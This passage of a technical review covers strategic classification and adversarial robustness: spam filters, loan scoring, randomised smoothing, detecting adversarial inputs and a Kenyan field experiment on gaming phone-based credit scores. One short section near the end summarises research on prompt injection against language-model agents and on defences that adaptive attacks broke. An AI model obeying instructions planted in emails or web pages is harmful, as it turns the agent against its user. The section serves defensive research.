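
The example relies on storing a list of applicants in the digits of a number, which lenders don't do when they score loan applications. Filmus and colleagues exclude such constructions by requiring one formula for the classifiers, with a fixed number of adjustable parameters, and another for the points each person can reach. Both formulas may use arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms, and may include phrases such as "there is a point such that". A formula of this kind can divide a line into only a limited number of pieces, whatever values its parameters take, so it can't store ever longer lists. Filmus and colleagues prove that under this condition the class is still learnable after people respond.

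The condition covers most models in common use, including polynomial classifiers, decision trees of limited depth, and neural networks of a fixed size with the usual activation functions. It also covers most standard measures of distance. It allows some people to move further than others, provided a formula of the same kind gives the distance. Periodic patterns don't meet the condition. For example, if people could move by roughly any multiple of a fixed amount, each person's reachable points would form an endless series of separate intervals, and learnable classes could again become unlearnable.

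The theorem is less informative about how much data a learner needs. Its most general bound contains a constant that can't be calculated from the proof. If the formulas use only polynomials and no phrases such as "there is", the VC dimension after gaming is at most proportional to the number of features times the square of the number of parameters, times a logarithmic factor. Cubic polynomials in 10 features have 286 parameters and a VC dimension of 286 without gaming, while the product of features and squared parameters in the bound is about 818,000. The true figure may be far lower, but a lender couldn't plan its data collection around this bound. As in Cohen and colleagues' theorem on data, the guarantee applies to a learner that minimises errors after people have moved, so it doesn't mean that an unchanged algorithm will succeed.

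### Running time and unknown moves

Most of these theorems cover only the number of examples, mistakes or calls to the learner, not the rest of the computation. With a trillion disguised messages, the boosting procedure makes relatively few calls to the learner, but it still has to store the messages and update their weights. Montasser and colleagues suggest replacing the stored list with a method that draws disguises at random in proportion to their current weights, though its speed depends on the disguises. In the expert procedure, the number of experts can grow very quickly. If each mistaken rejection splits every expert into 20, five mistaken rejections turn one expert into 3.2 million.

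Probably no fast procedure works for every problem. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Bubeck and colleagues, who found a problem that is quick to learn without an adversary but, under plausible assumptions about computation, takes far too long to learn robustly. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) still describes the computational relationship between ordinary and robust learning as poorly understood. Without the assumption that a perfect classifier exists, the method that Montasser and colleagues mention takes time exponential in the VC dimension of the models the learner returns.

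The expert procedure also requires data on whether rejected applicants would have repaid, because it updates after mistaken rejections. Many lenders can't get this data.

Finally, the lender has to know which moves are possible. Cohen and colleagues relax this requirement slightly by giving the lender a finite list of candidate graphs, one of which is correct. The lender sees applicants' true features and one move by each. A graph with too many arrows would be consistent with all these moves, so the lender chooses the graph with the fewest arrows that is consistent with both the moves and the labels. The extra data needed grows only with k times the logarithm of the number of candidates. But the guarantee is much weaker when applicants arrive one at a time and the lender sees their true features only after committing to a rule. With n candidate graphs and n possible rules, a deterministic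 lender can make n − 1 mistakes before it finds the right rule.

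## Can a model that is already trained be protected when it is used?

A provider that has bought a finished model can't retrain it. It can only change what happens to an input before and after the model scores it.

### Guessing the original message

Adversarial risk analysis drops the usual assumption that the defender knows the attacker's goals, beliefs and costs. The defender describes her uncertainty about the attacker with probabilities, works out what he would do under many possible goals and beliefs, and makes the decision with the highest expected value. *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to spam filters.

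When a message x' arrives, their filter lists every original x that a spammer could have turned into x'. For each one it simulates the spammer many times, and each time draws his payoffs, his costs and his beliefs about the filter from the defender's distributions. The share of runs in which he turns x into x' gives an estimate of A(x → x'), the probability of that change. The filter then compares

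Σ_x A(x → x') · P(x, spam) with P(x', legitimate),

where P(x, spam) is the share of all mail that is spam and started out as x. The correction that Dalvi and colleagues used in 2004 is the special case in which every A(x → x') is 0 or 1.

Both versions need P(x, spam), which a black-box model doesn't return. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, offer a version that needs only the model's scores:

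p*(x') = Σ_x P(x | x') · p(x).

Here P(x | x') is the probability that a message arriving as x' started out as x. The provider scores each candidate original with the unchanged model and averages the scores, in practice over a sample of candidates. To get each candidate, it draws a message from a model of clean mail, draws a label for it, and simulates the spammer's changes if the label is spam. It keeps the original message if the result is close enough to x'. The provider therefore needs some clean mail as well as the trained model, but it doesn't need to see inside the trained model.

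Take the batch of 100 messages again, in the version where "cheap" is essential to the advertisement. Of the 30 messages with only "cheap", 20 were spam, and the 4 messages with both words were all legitimate. Suppose the simulations suggest that 80% of spammers will add "phonology". Then 16 spam messages arrive with both words, alongside the 4 legitimate ones. A message with both words has an 80% chance of having started with "cheap" alone, which scores 0.67, and a 20% chance of being unaltered, which scores 0. The average is

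0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.53,

so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the message, although the model on its own gives it a score of 0.

Of those 20 messages, 80% are spam, but the averaging formula gives 53%. Its estimate is too low because it doesn't account for the fact that legitimate senders never add words, so a message that started with "cheap" alone and now contains both words must be spam. The 2019 formula uses this fact, which also lowers its estimate for messages that still arrive with "cheap" alone. Only 4 of those 14 messages are spam, so the 2019 formula delivers all 14, while the averaging formula still gives them 0.67 and blocks them.

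If the forecast is right, the 2019 formula makes 8 mistakes per 100 messages and the averaging formula makes 14. But spammers who notice that plain "cheap" now gets through will stop adding the second word. The 2019 formula then makes 24 mistakes, while the averaging formula still makes 14. Both formulas predict how spammers will respond to the filter they expect, whereas a Stackelberg leader chooses a rule that still works well after spammers have seen it and responded. The averaging formula does better here only because it happens to produce the same rule as the linear program would.

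### Tests on spam and malware

In 2019, Naveiro and colleagues tested their method on 4,601 emails described by 54 words, with a simulated spammer who could add one word. Ordinary naive Bayes was 76% accurate and missed half of the spam. The corrected filter was 92% accurate and missed 18%. On the Enron emails, when the spammer could add two words, naive Bayes missed all the spam and was 53% accurate, while a faster version of the corrected filter was 82% accurate.

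More surprisingly, the corrected filter did better on attacked mail than naive Bayes did on unaltered mail. Naveiro and colleagues explain that adding a word cost so little that the filter's calculations had almost every spammer doing it. The filter therefore rated messages that looked like unaltered spam as less likely to be spam, and blocked fewer legitimate ones. The same reasoning let plain "cheap" through in the example, and it would fail in the same way if spammers stopped adding words. The simulated spammer's payoffs and costs were also exactly the averages used in the filter.

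The 2020 experiment used a standard classifier that sorts programs into trojans, adware, viruses and harmless software using 76 yes-or-no features. Its accuracy was 68% on unaltered programs and 52% when an attacker could change one feature. Averaging over simulated originals raised accuracy back to 66%. Gallego and colleagues also tried averaging over all programs one change away from the one received, treating each as equally likely. Accuracy stayed at 52%, so the gain came from modelling the attacker, not from averaging alone. Here too, the defender's assumptions were centred on the attacker's true values.

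The method is slow when there are many possible originals, because the filter has to simulate the spammer for each one. In the 2019 tests, checking a random half of the possible originals lowered accuracy only from 91.9% to 90.5%, but checking a tenth lowered it to 84.1%.

Sampling does not work for images. A simulated attack on a randomly drawn picture will almost never produce something close to the picture that arrived, so the defender would throw away nearly every sample. For large problems, Gallego and colleagues therefore move the work to the training stage, where they can simulate attacks forwards, from the original to the altered version, which is much easier than working backwards. Their method attacks the training images, with some randomness in the strength of the attacks, and trains the network to respond similarly to both versions of each image. This is robust learning, so it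 does not help someone whose image classifier is already trained.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing doesn't require a model of the attacker. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs the unchanged classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise is meant to make the result insensitive to small changes in the input. Unlike a randomised threshold, it isn't meant to make the answer unpredictable to the attacker, and with enough copies the vote nearly always gives the same answer.

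Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove exactly how insensitive. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer, and p_B the share that get the runner-up. No change to the input smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, and R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is enough to turn one black pixel white, or to change a thousand pixels by about 3% each.

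With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. The formula works because moving the input also moves the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if the move is small compared with the noise. In the worst case, the classifier's other answers all lie in the direction the attacker moves. Even then, a move of 0.3 leaves the original answer with at least 75% of the votes, and it takes a move of 0.64 to bring it down to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no one can guarantee a larger distance without knowing more about the classifier than these vote shares.

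The defender can't compute the shares exactly for a neural network, so she estimates them from a large sample. In the 2019 experiments, certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories, used 100,000 noisy copies and took 110 seconds, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. Even when all 100,000 copies get the same label, the largest distance she can certify is about 3.8σ. Returning an answer without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close.

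### Why the model has to cope with noise

The formula holds for any classifier, but it guarantees very little if the classifier is unreliable on noisy inputs. Ordinary image classifiers usually are, because they weren't trained on very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by training their network on noisy images, which someone with a finished model can't do. Their system correctly classified 49% of test images with a guaranteed distance of at least 0.5, a share known as its certified accuracy.

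In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) put a denoiser, a separate network that removes noise from images, in front of a classifier without changing the classifier itself. The denoiser raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a distance of 0.5 from 4% to 33% when they could see inside the classifier while training the denoiser, and to 31% when they could only query the classifier and used other classifiers as stand-ins. A classifier of the same type trained on noisy images reached 52%. They also applied the method to four commercial image-recognition services.

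Earlier defences aimed to remove the attacker's changes from an image, but stronger attacks soon broke these defences. The denoiser in this method has an easier task because it only needs to remove the noise that the defender has just added, and she knows the distribution of that noise.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, are well suited to this. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined a diffusion model with a classifier, both publicly available, without further training. The table compares the combination's certified accuracy on ImageNet with the best result at each distance among models trained specially for smoothing.

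| Guaranteed distance | Off-the-shelf models | Best specially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 57.0% |
| 1.0 | 54.3% | 44.6% |
| 2.0 | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| 3.0 | 13.1% | 23.4% |

For small changes, an unchanged off-the-shelf classifier beat classifiers built to resist them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the off-the-shelf models had learned from extra data. Smoothing also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, from 88.6% for the classifier alone to 82.8% at the noise level used for a distance of 0.5 and 60% at the level used for distances of 2.0 and 3.0.

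Heavy noise destroys detail that the denoiser has to fill in. Diffusion models normally work in many small steps, but Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers did better on images denoised in a single step, probably because each further step adds new noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which uses their system as a baseline, also found that the randomness of extra steps lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the remaining mismatch between denoised images and the clean images the classifier was trained on. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) protects CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, by adapting a text-to-image model as the denoiser without using any real training images.

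The amount of computation needed for certification is still a problem. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the model per image, and even an error rate below 0.1% makes it unsuitable where a guarantee has to be absolute. *LipNeXt* instead uses a network with a built-in limit on how fast its output can change, which means replacing the trained model. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) keeps the smoothing but replaces most of the sampling with a calculation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, it reports 81% certified accuracy at a distance of 3.0, compared with 29% for an earlier method, and certification that is nearly ten times as fast. Distance here is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the table. The calculation also treats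 the network as linear near each image, so the certificates are only as reliable as that approximation.

A guaranteed distance is less useful against spammers and loan applicants. If each word in an email is a feature with the value 0 or 1, changing four words moves the message by a distance of 2, which is already a large distance for smoothing. Smoothing with equal noise on every feature also ignores how hard each feature is to change. In the earlier website example, it would treat the feature that attackers could fake with no effort the same as the one they couldn't fake.

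### Refusing suspicious inputs

A defender might also leave the model unchanged and refuse to decide on any input that looks tampered with. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that detecting tampering is closer in difficulty to classifying tampered inputs correctly than it seems.

Suppose distance is the number of words changed, and a detector withstands four changes. This means that it labels the original message correctly, and after up to four changes it either still gives the right label or refuses. Tramèr's theorem implies that a classifier that never refuses can then withstand two changes. The classifier uses the detector's label whenever there is one. If the detector refuses a message, the classifier searches all messages within two changes of it for one that the detector accepts, and copies that label. If the spammer made at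 most two changes, the search always finds such a message, because the original is within reach and the detector accepts it. Any message it finds is at most two changes from the altered message, and therefore at most four from the original, so the detector labels it correctly.

The same argument works for any distance ε, under any measure of distance that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. A detector that withstands changes up to ε yields a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2 and whose error rate under attack is no higher. Tramèr also proves the converse. A classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2 becomes a detector that withstands changes up to ε if it refuses every input within ε/2 of another that it classifies differently. This detector may refuse more unaltered inputs, so its accuracy on them may be no better than the classifier's accuracy under attack.

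Both constructions leave the trained model unchanged and need no further data, but they can take a very long time to run. With 30 words, only 466 messages lie within two changes of any given one. For a neural network that classifies images, an exact search is intractable, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical robust classifier. Tramèr uses it to check claims about detectors. He argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing time does, so a slow classifier far better than any known one would be almost as surprising as a fast one.

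He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best then available. One detector, for example, was said to have 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images against changes of up to 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of up to 1.45. The best known classifier had 30% accuracy at that size. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, not on attackers who knew about the detector and tried to get past it. Stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors. Results for detectors with mathematical guarantees fitted the theorem closely. The best certified classifier in the comparison had 39% accuracy at one distance, and a certified detector had 37% at twice that distance.

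So a detector that refuses suspicious inputs can withstand at most twice the distance that a classifier could with the same data and unlimited computing time. A detector can still be worthwhile, since it may be practical where the equivalent classifier would be too slow to use. For spam there is no doubling, because only spammers alter their mail and a provider can block whatever the detector refuses. Blocking turns the detector into a classifier that withstands the same number of changes with no search needed, so building the detector can't have been easier than building that classifier.

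The theorem counts refusing an altered input as a success, but someone may still have to deal with the refused case. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make a smoothed classifier abstain at a high rate by pushing the vote close to a tie. If each abstention goes to a security team that can inspect 200 cases a day, an attacker can use up the team's time without getting any input misclassified. The theorem also doesn't apply to many of the cost functions used to model applicants, because they aren't symmetric. Hardt and colleagues' separable costs are an example.

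### Restricting what a language model can do

Language-model agents that read emails or web pages may encounter instructions planted by an outsider. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that restricts the agent's actions and leaves the language model unchanged. CaMeL plans each task from the user's request alone, and checks where outside data may go before it allows an action. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for such agents, it completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. In *SecAlign* (2024), Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues instead trained models to ignore planted instructions, and reported attack success rates below 10% with little loss of usefulness. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, including some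 that rely on training, with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. CaMeL's guarantee doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, but it covers only the agent's actions and the flow of data, so planted text could still make a summary misleading.

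## What if the adversary is unknown or the training data were already gamed?

To optimise q(x), a provider needs to know what spammers would send if no filter stopped them and what it costs them to disguise it. A provider that has run a filter for years may know neither, because its data show only how spammers responded to that filter. Adversarial risk analysis puts probabilities on the spammers' aims, but the provider still needs some basis for choosing those probabilities.

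### Learning from disguised spam

In the version of the 100-message example where spammers must use "cheap", they lose half the value if they add "phonology". Suppose the provider has long blocked every message that contains "cheap" but not "phonology", so all 20 spammers now add "phonology". The provider then collects new training data.

| Contains "cheap" | Contains "phonology" | Legitimate | Spam | p(x) from new data | p(x) from clean data |
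|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| yes | yes | 4 | 20 | 0.83 | 0 |
| no | either | 66 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner is right that 83% of messages with both words are spam while the old filter is in force. The error comes from putting these probabilities into the linear program for q(x), which assumes that past attacks show what spammers prefer. On that assumption, spammers like having "phonology" in their messages and would lose half the value by leaving it out. The best rule then appears to block half of the messages with both words and deliver everything else, with a predicted score of 68. In fact, the spammers drop "phonology", get through every time at full value, and bring the score down to 58. Blocking nothing scores 60, and the best rule, which blocks everything containing "cheap", scores 66.

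More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because under the old filter a spammer who preferred to use both words would have sent the same message as one who preferred "cheap" alone. More generally, Podimata points out that a decision-maker can't recover people's original features from what they present, even if it knows their labels, values and costs. The provider needs data collected under a different rule, for example during a few weeks without a filter.

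Firms often retrain instead on whatever data has come in since the last update. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, simulated this with a linear model of three behaviours, in which the most predictive behaviour was also the easiest to change. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.27 before people responded and 3,961 afterwards. Predicting the average for everyone would have given about 10. Retraining on all the data so far reduced the error to 626, then 8.4, then 4.4, but it took about a thousand rounds to get close to 1.94, the error of a rule that allowed for people's responses from the start. Retraining on only the latest data never converged. The weight on the easily changed behaviour alternated between high and low, much as the 2004 spam filter had alternated between two levels of performance.

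Björkegren and colleagues chose this simulation to show how badly standard methods can fail, so the numbers aren't typical. The simulation also shows that rough knowledge of the costs can help. A rule that assumed costs were twice their true values, and ignored how changing one behaviour affects the cost of changing another, started with an error of 10.8. Two rounds of retraining reduced this to 2.5.

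### Attackers with unknown aims

Loiseau and Roussillon study a defender who doesn't know which type of attacker she faces. An attacker of type i gains U_i(x) if an attack with features x gets through and loses L_i(x) if she detects it. She loses what he gains, and false alarms also reduce her payoff. She knows the payoffs of every type and how likely each type is, so this is a Bayesian game. Attackers can send any x, so they don't start from an original message that they have to disguise.

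Suppose she wants to hold attackers of type i to an average gain of at most G_i. Sending x earns such an attacker

(1 − q(x)) · U_i(x) − q(x) · L_i(x),

which is no more than G_i if q(x) is at least (U_i(x) − G_i) / (U_i(x) + L_i(x)). To hold every type to its limit, she needs the largest of these values, or zero if they are all negative:

q(x) = max(0, max_i (U_i(x) − G_i) / (U_i(x) + L_i(x))).

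A higher q(x) would only add false alarms. The defender therefore needs to choose only one number for each type of attacker, rather than a separate blocking probability for every possible input. Loiseau and Roussillon prove that the best choice of these numbers gives an equilibrium strategy, and that no other rule has a better worst case. In the two-word case where spammers could change either word, all spammers had the same payoffs, so there is only one number to choose. Its best value is G = 0.5, which blocks half of the messages that contain only "cheap" and no other messages, the same result as the linear program.

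To carry out this rule with ordinary threshold classifiers, the defender draws a threshold at random between 0 and 1 and flags x if q(x) is at least that high. Lisý and colleagues also randomised a threshold, but they applied it to the score of an existing detector, whereas q is computed from the attackers' payoffs. Once the G_i are fixed, these classifiers have a VC dimension of only 1.

This makes learning easier than it would be against a source of attacks that never reacts. The best filter against such a source compares how common each input is among attacks and among legitimate traffic, so it can take any form if those frequencies are unrestricted. Strategic attackers are more predictable because their payoffs determine what is worth sending. The learner only has to find the numbers G_i, which it can do by solving a linear program on N labelled examples. The program's size depends on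 N, not on the number of possible inputs. As N grows, the probability that the solution is exactly optimal approaches 1 exponentially fast, though the theorem doesn't give the rate.

The method also works with one kind of gamed data. The learner uses only the number of past attacks of each type, not what they looked like, so it doesn't matter if attackers disguised them to get past an earlier filter. But someone still has to recognise each one as an attack and work out its type.

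The defender also needs a list of types that includes the attackers she faces, with the right payoffs. The method helps little if there are many types. In Vorobeychik's model, each preferred message is effectively a separate type, so there could be as many types as inputs.

In 2021 Loiseau and Roussillon illustrated the rule with 284,807 card transactions that European cardholders made in September 2013, of which about 0.17% were fraudulent. They replaced the real fraudsters with a single simulated type, who gains the amount A of a transaction if it goes through and nothing if the bank stops it. Blocking a valid transaction costs the bank a fraction ℓ of the amount. The formula becomes

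q(A) = max(0, 1 − G/A),

so the bank lets through everything up to G and flags larger transactions increasingly often. A fraudster who tries any larger amount earns G on average.

When ℓ is 0.006, the bank flags a €700 transaction about 90% of the time, which implies a G of about €70. When ℓ is 0.074, it flags the same transaction about 10% of the time, and G is about €630. Because this version looks only at the amount, it blocks valid €700 purchases just as often as fraudulent ones. Loiseau and Roussillon present it to illustrate the equilibrium, not as something a bank could use. A real system would need other features that make some transactions less useful to a fraudster than others of the same size.

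### Learning what attackers prefer

A defender who can't list the attackers' payoffs may be able to learn them from past attacks. Shi, Procaccia and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem*, study a defender who does this and then uses what she has learned to mislead attackers. In this game it is the defender who manipulates features. She can make a Linux server answer probes as if it ran Windows, for example, or set up decoy machines. Attackers see only the apparent features x_i of each machine i, and attack it with probability proportional to

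exp(Σ_k w_k · x_ik),

where the unknown weight w_k measures how much they like feature k.

If two machines look identical except that one appears to run Windows, and attackers choose that one three times as often, the weight on Windows is ln 3, or about 1.1. With m features, m arrangements of this kind are enough to find all the weights. The number of attacks the defender has to observe under each arrangement grows with

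(α⁴m⁴ / (ρε²)) · log(nm/δ).

Here n is the number of machines, ρ is the smallest probability of attack on any of them, and δ is the chance of failure. The learner estimates any machine's attractiveness to within a factor of 1 + ε. The quantity α measures how hard it is to separate the effects of different features, and is at most 1 if the defender varies one feature at a time. Doubling the number of features multiplies the number of attacks needed by about 16 under each arrangement, and by about 32 in total. In simulations, Shi and colleagues needed far fewer attacks than the formula suggests.

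The defender can collect these data on a network of decoys, where attacks do no harm. She can then choose the arrangements herself, which she can't do with ordinary records. An earlier guarantee by Sinha and colleagues depends heavily on which defender strategies the past data cover. The mail provider failed because its records covered only a single filter.

Attackers who know they are being studied may choose targets to mislead the observer. Shi and colleagues prove that learning still works if attackers alter no more than a fraction ερ/(4αm) of the data, although the error bound triples. This is very little protection, since with m = 6 features, ε = 0.1, ρ = 0.05 and α = 1, the guarantee holds only if they alter no more than about one attack in 4,800.

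Once the defender has learned the weights, she plans which features to show. If the damage from an attack ranges from −1 to 1 and ε is at most 1/4, planning with the estimated weights leads to at most 8ε more damage than planning with the true ones, plus any optimisation error. Like the 2Mε bound, this one is proportional to the learning error, because these attackers, unlike the poachers, shift gradually between targets. Finding the best plan is NP-hard even with a single yes-or-no feature, but an approximate method handled networks of up to 200 machines.

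In one simulated case, a credit bureau has ten machines, and the attacker looks for Linux machines that run both a database and a mail service. Five database servers fit this description, with losses of 0.4 for three of them and 0.8 for the other two, so the expected loss is 0.56. The defender's budget is too small to disguise everything. Her best plan is to hide the mail service on the two most valuable servers and make a mail server with a loss of 0.1 look like a Linux machine with a database. The attacker now chooses among four machines, and the expected loss falls to 0.325.

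This works only if attackers' preferences stay the same once the deception begins. Some attackers avoid targets that look too good to be true. The learner can account for this if those attackers already avoided such targets in the training data, but not if they become suspicious because of the deception.

### When the model of people's responses is wrong

Attackers and applicants rarely follow a formula exactly. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, ask how much a decision-maker loses by relying on an incorrect response model. They study performative prediction, in which the choice of predictive model affects the data that arrive afterwards.

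In this procedure, the decision-maker tries out a variety of rules and records how people respond to each. It then fits a simple model of people's responses and chooses the rule that would do best if that model were true. Suppose a lender assumes that people will raise their scores by up to some amount b if that gets them to the threshold. If 15% of applicants bunch at the threshold, and older records show that 15% of people have true scores no more than 0.3 below it, the estimate of b is 0.3. The lender still needs records of ungamed scores.

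Lin and Zrnic prove that the chosen rule's extra loss, compared with the best possible rule, is at most

2 · (misspecification error + sampling error).

The misspecification error is the largest error that the response model could make in predicting the loss from any rule, even if it were fitted with unlimited data. The sampling error is the additional error from having only n observations. The factor of two arises for the same reason as it did for errors in p(x).

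More data can't remove the misspecification error, but for simple response models it shrinks the sampling error roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of data points. The alternative is to assume nothing about how people respond and experiment with rules to see which does best. Lin and Zrnic compare their guarantee with one for a method of this kind, whose extra loss shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of adjustable parameters in the rule. With ten parameters, a lender using a response model needs about four times as much data to halve the sampling error, while a lender using the experimental method needs about 2,000 times as much to halve the extra loss.

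A wrong response model can therefore give a better guarantee than no model until the dataset is very large. If the misspecification error is 0.1, the guarantee with a response model levels off at an extra loss of 0.2. Ignoring constants, the method without a response model needs about 49 million observations to match that guarantee, and has the better one with more data. Both figures are upper bounds, so the actual losses could compare differently.

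The size of the misspecification error depends on what the model gets wrong. If 95% of applicants respond as the fitted model predicts and the other 5% respond arbitrarily, the model can misjudge the error rate of any rule by at most five percentage points, and the lender loses at most ten points of accuracy. Getting the costs slightly wrong can be much worse. In the earlier loan example, a small mistake about how far people could raise their scores made half of the decisions wrong. The misspecification error was therefore at least 50 percentage points, which puts the bound on the lender's loss at 100 points or more, a limit that any rule would meet.

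That example is extreme because half of the applicants had the same score. If instead no interval of length 0.1 contains more than 5% of applicants' scores, a mistake of 0.2 about how far applicants can move changes the predicted behaviour of at most 10% of them. A lender can check how its applicants' scores are distributed before it decides how precisely to measure how far applicants can move.

In Lin and Zrnic's 2023 experiments on simulated data, the extra loss quickly approached zero when the response model was right, but soon levelled off above zero when it was wrong. The losses of a method that used no response model fell slowly. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) builds on the same bound and concludes that the procedure gets close to the true optimum if the misspecification is small enough.

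### Measuring the cost of gaming in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues measured these costs in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that decide how much to lend based on how applicants use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app paid people based on what it predicted about them. One weekly challenge offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (around $10) if the app classified the participant as a high earner.

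Participants had the app for about 16 weeks. It recorded the timing of calls and texts and other details of phone use, but not the content of messages. In some weeks the app offered no reward for changing behaviour, which showed how people normally used their phones. In others, it paid randomly chosen participants to change a single behaviour, for example with 3 shillings for each text they sent. Because assignment was random, the difference between the groups measured the effect of the payment. The researchers had also told everyone about effective ways to change each behaviour, since people would probably discover them eventually.

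The model assumes that the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change. A person who gets β for each extra unit then changes the behaviour by

γβ/α,

where α is how hard the behaviour is to change and γ is how good that person is at gaming. If a small payment produces a large change, α must be low. Outgoing texts had an estimated α of 0.035 and outgoing calls 0.591, so the same payment changed the number of texts about 17 times as much. People found it harder to change how many messages they received than how many they sent. The 90th percentile of participants found gaming 2.5 times as easy as the 10th.

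These differences between people damage predictions. If everyone were equally good at gaming, all scores would rise by the same amount, and the researchers could subtract it. When some people gain more than others, a high score may reflect either high income or skill at gaming.

The ordinary rule for income came from LASSO, a form of regression that gives many features a weight of zero. It paid 0.625 US cents for each outgoing call, deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text and added 0.065 cents for each incoming text. The strategy-robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the weight on outgoing texts to 0.107 cents and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were harder to manipulate.

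The table shows the typical prediction error (root mean squared error) in dollars. The last two columns combine the results for income, intelligence and overall phone activity.

| | Income: ordinary | Income: robust | All three: ordinary | All three: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for gaming | 3.55 | 3.55 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Reward, rule kept secret | 3.24 | 3.23 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Reward, rule shown | 3.87 | 3.66 | 4.93 | 4.31 |

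When participants could see the rule, the robust version's error was 13% lower than the ordinary one's across all three targets and 5% lower for income. Showing people the ordinary rule raised its overall error by 23%. The public robust rule's error was only 8% higher than the secret ordinary rule's, which suggests that a lender might be able to publish its rule with a modest loss of accuracy.

The evidence is more limited than the number of participants suggests. The overall comparison of the two public rules uses 252 weekly observations for one and 216 for the other. Even without gaming, a three-feature rule based on phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% in intelligence, compared with 62% in phone activity. Most of the error in predicting income would therefore have remained under any rule.

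People's responses were noisy too. Participants who saw the income rule made about 12 more calls a week and sent about 16 fewer texts. The rule rewarded both changes, but neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. When the rule was secret, the average changes went in the opposite direction from the one it rewarded. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) cites this noise in criticizing models that assume everyone responds perfectly, and argues that the best rules under those models can have severe side effects when people behave differently.

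Few lenders could run an experiment like this before setting a rule. As a cheaper alternative, Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by their predictions were too low, but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs. Such predictions are probably good enough to identify which behaviours are easy to game, but not to set exact weights.

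### Could a separate decision rule have used the same costs?

The Kenyan method is robust learning, because it puts people's responses into the regression itself. Apart from a penalty on large weights, it chooses the weights β (and a constant β₀) that minimise

Σ_i [y_i − β₀ − β · (x_i + C_i⁻¹β)]²,

where x_i is how person i normally uses the phone, C_i contains that person's manipulation costs, and y_i is what the researchers would like to pay. An ordinary regression leaves out the term C_i⁻¹β, which is how much the person changes each behaviour in response to the rule.

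A separate decision rule could also have used the same cost estimates. This follows from Björkegren and colleagues' use of squared error, though they don't make the argument. For someone with known behaviour and gaming ability, the expected squared error depends on y_i only through its average, apart from a term that no rule can change. An ordinary regression on data from the weeks without rewards can estimate that average. A second step can then use the costs to choose the payment rule that comes closest to that average after people respond. If the regression includes every behaviour and the measure of gaming ability, and neither method penalises large weights, this two-step method gives exactly the same rule as theirs.

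The learner has to keep enough information. The ordinary three-feature model had dropped evening texts, which the robust rule used. A lender that saw only that model's score could have shrunk all the weights together, but it couldn't have cut the weight on outgoing texts by 73% and the weight on calls by only 13%, as the robust rule did. The experiment shows that a rule that accounts for gaming can beat one that doesn't, but it didn't compare robust learning with an ordinary model that had a decision rule based on the same costs.

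One set of cost estimates was enough for predicting income, intelligence and phone activity, because the cost of sending another text doesn't depend on what the app predicts. A separate decision rule would also have allowed those estimates to be revised without refitting any of the three models.

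## What if people's responses change the outcome being predicted?

In the Kenyan experiment, sending more texts didn't make anyone earn more. Other responses do change the outcome, and Podimata calls these improvement rather than gaming. A borrower who opens extra credit cards to raise her score is as risky as before, but one who pays off her debts may become less likely to default.

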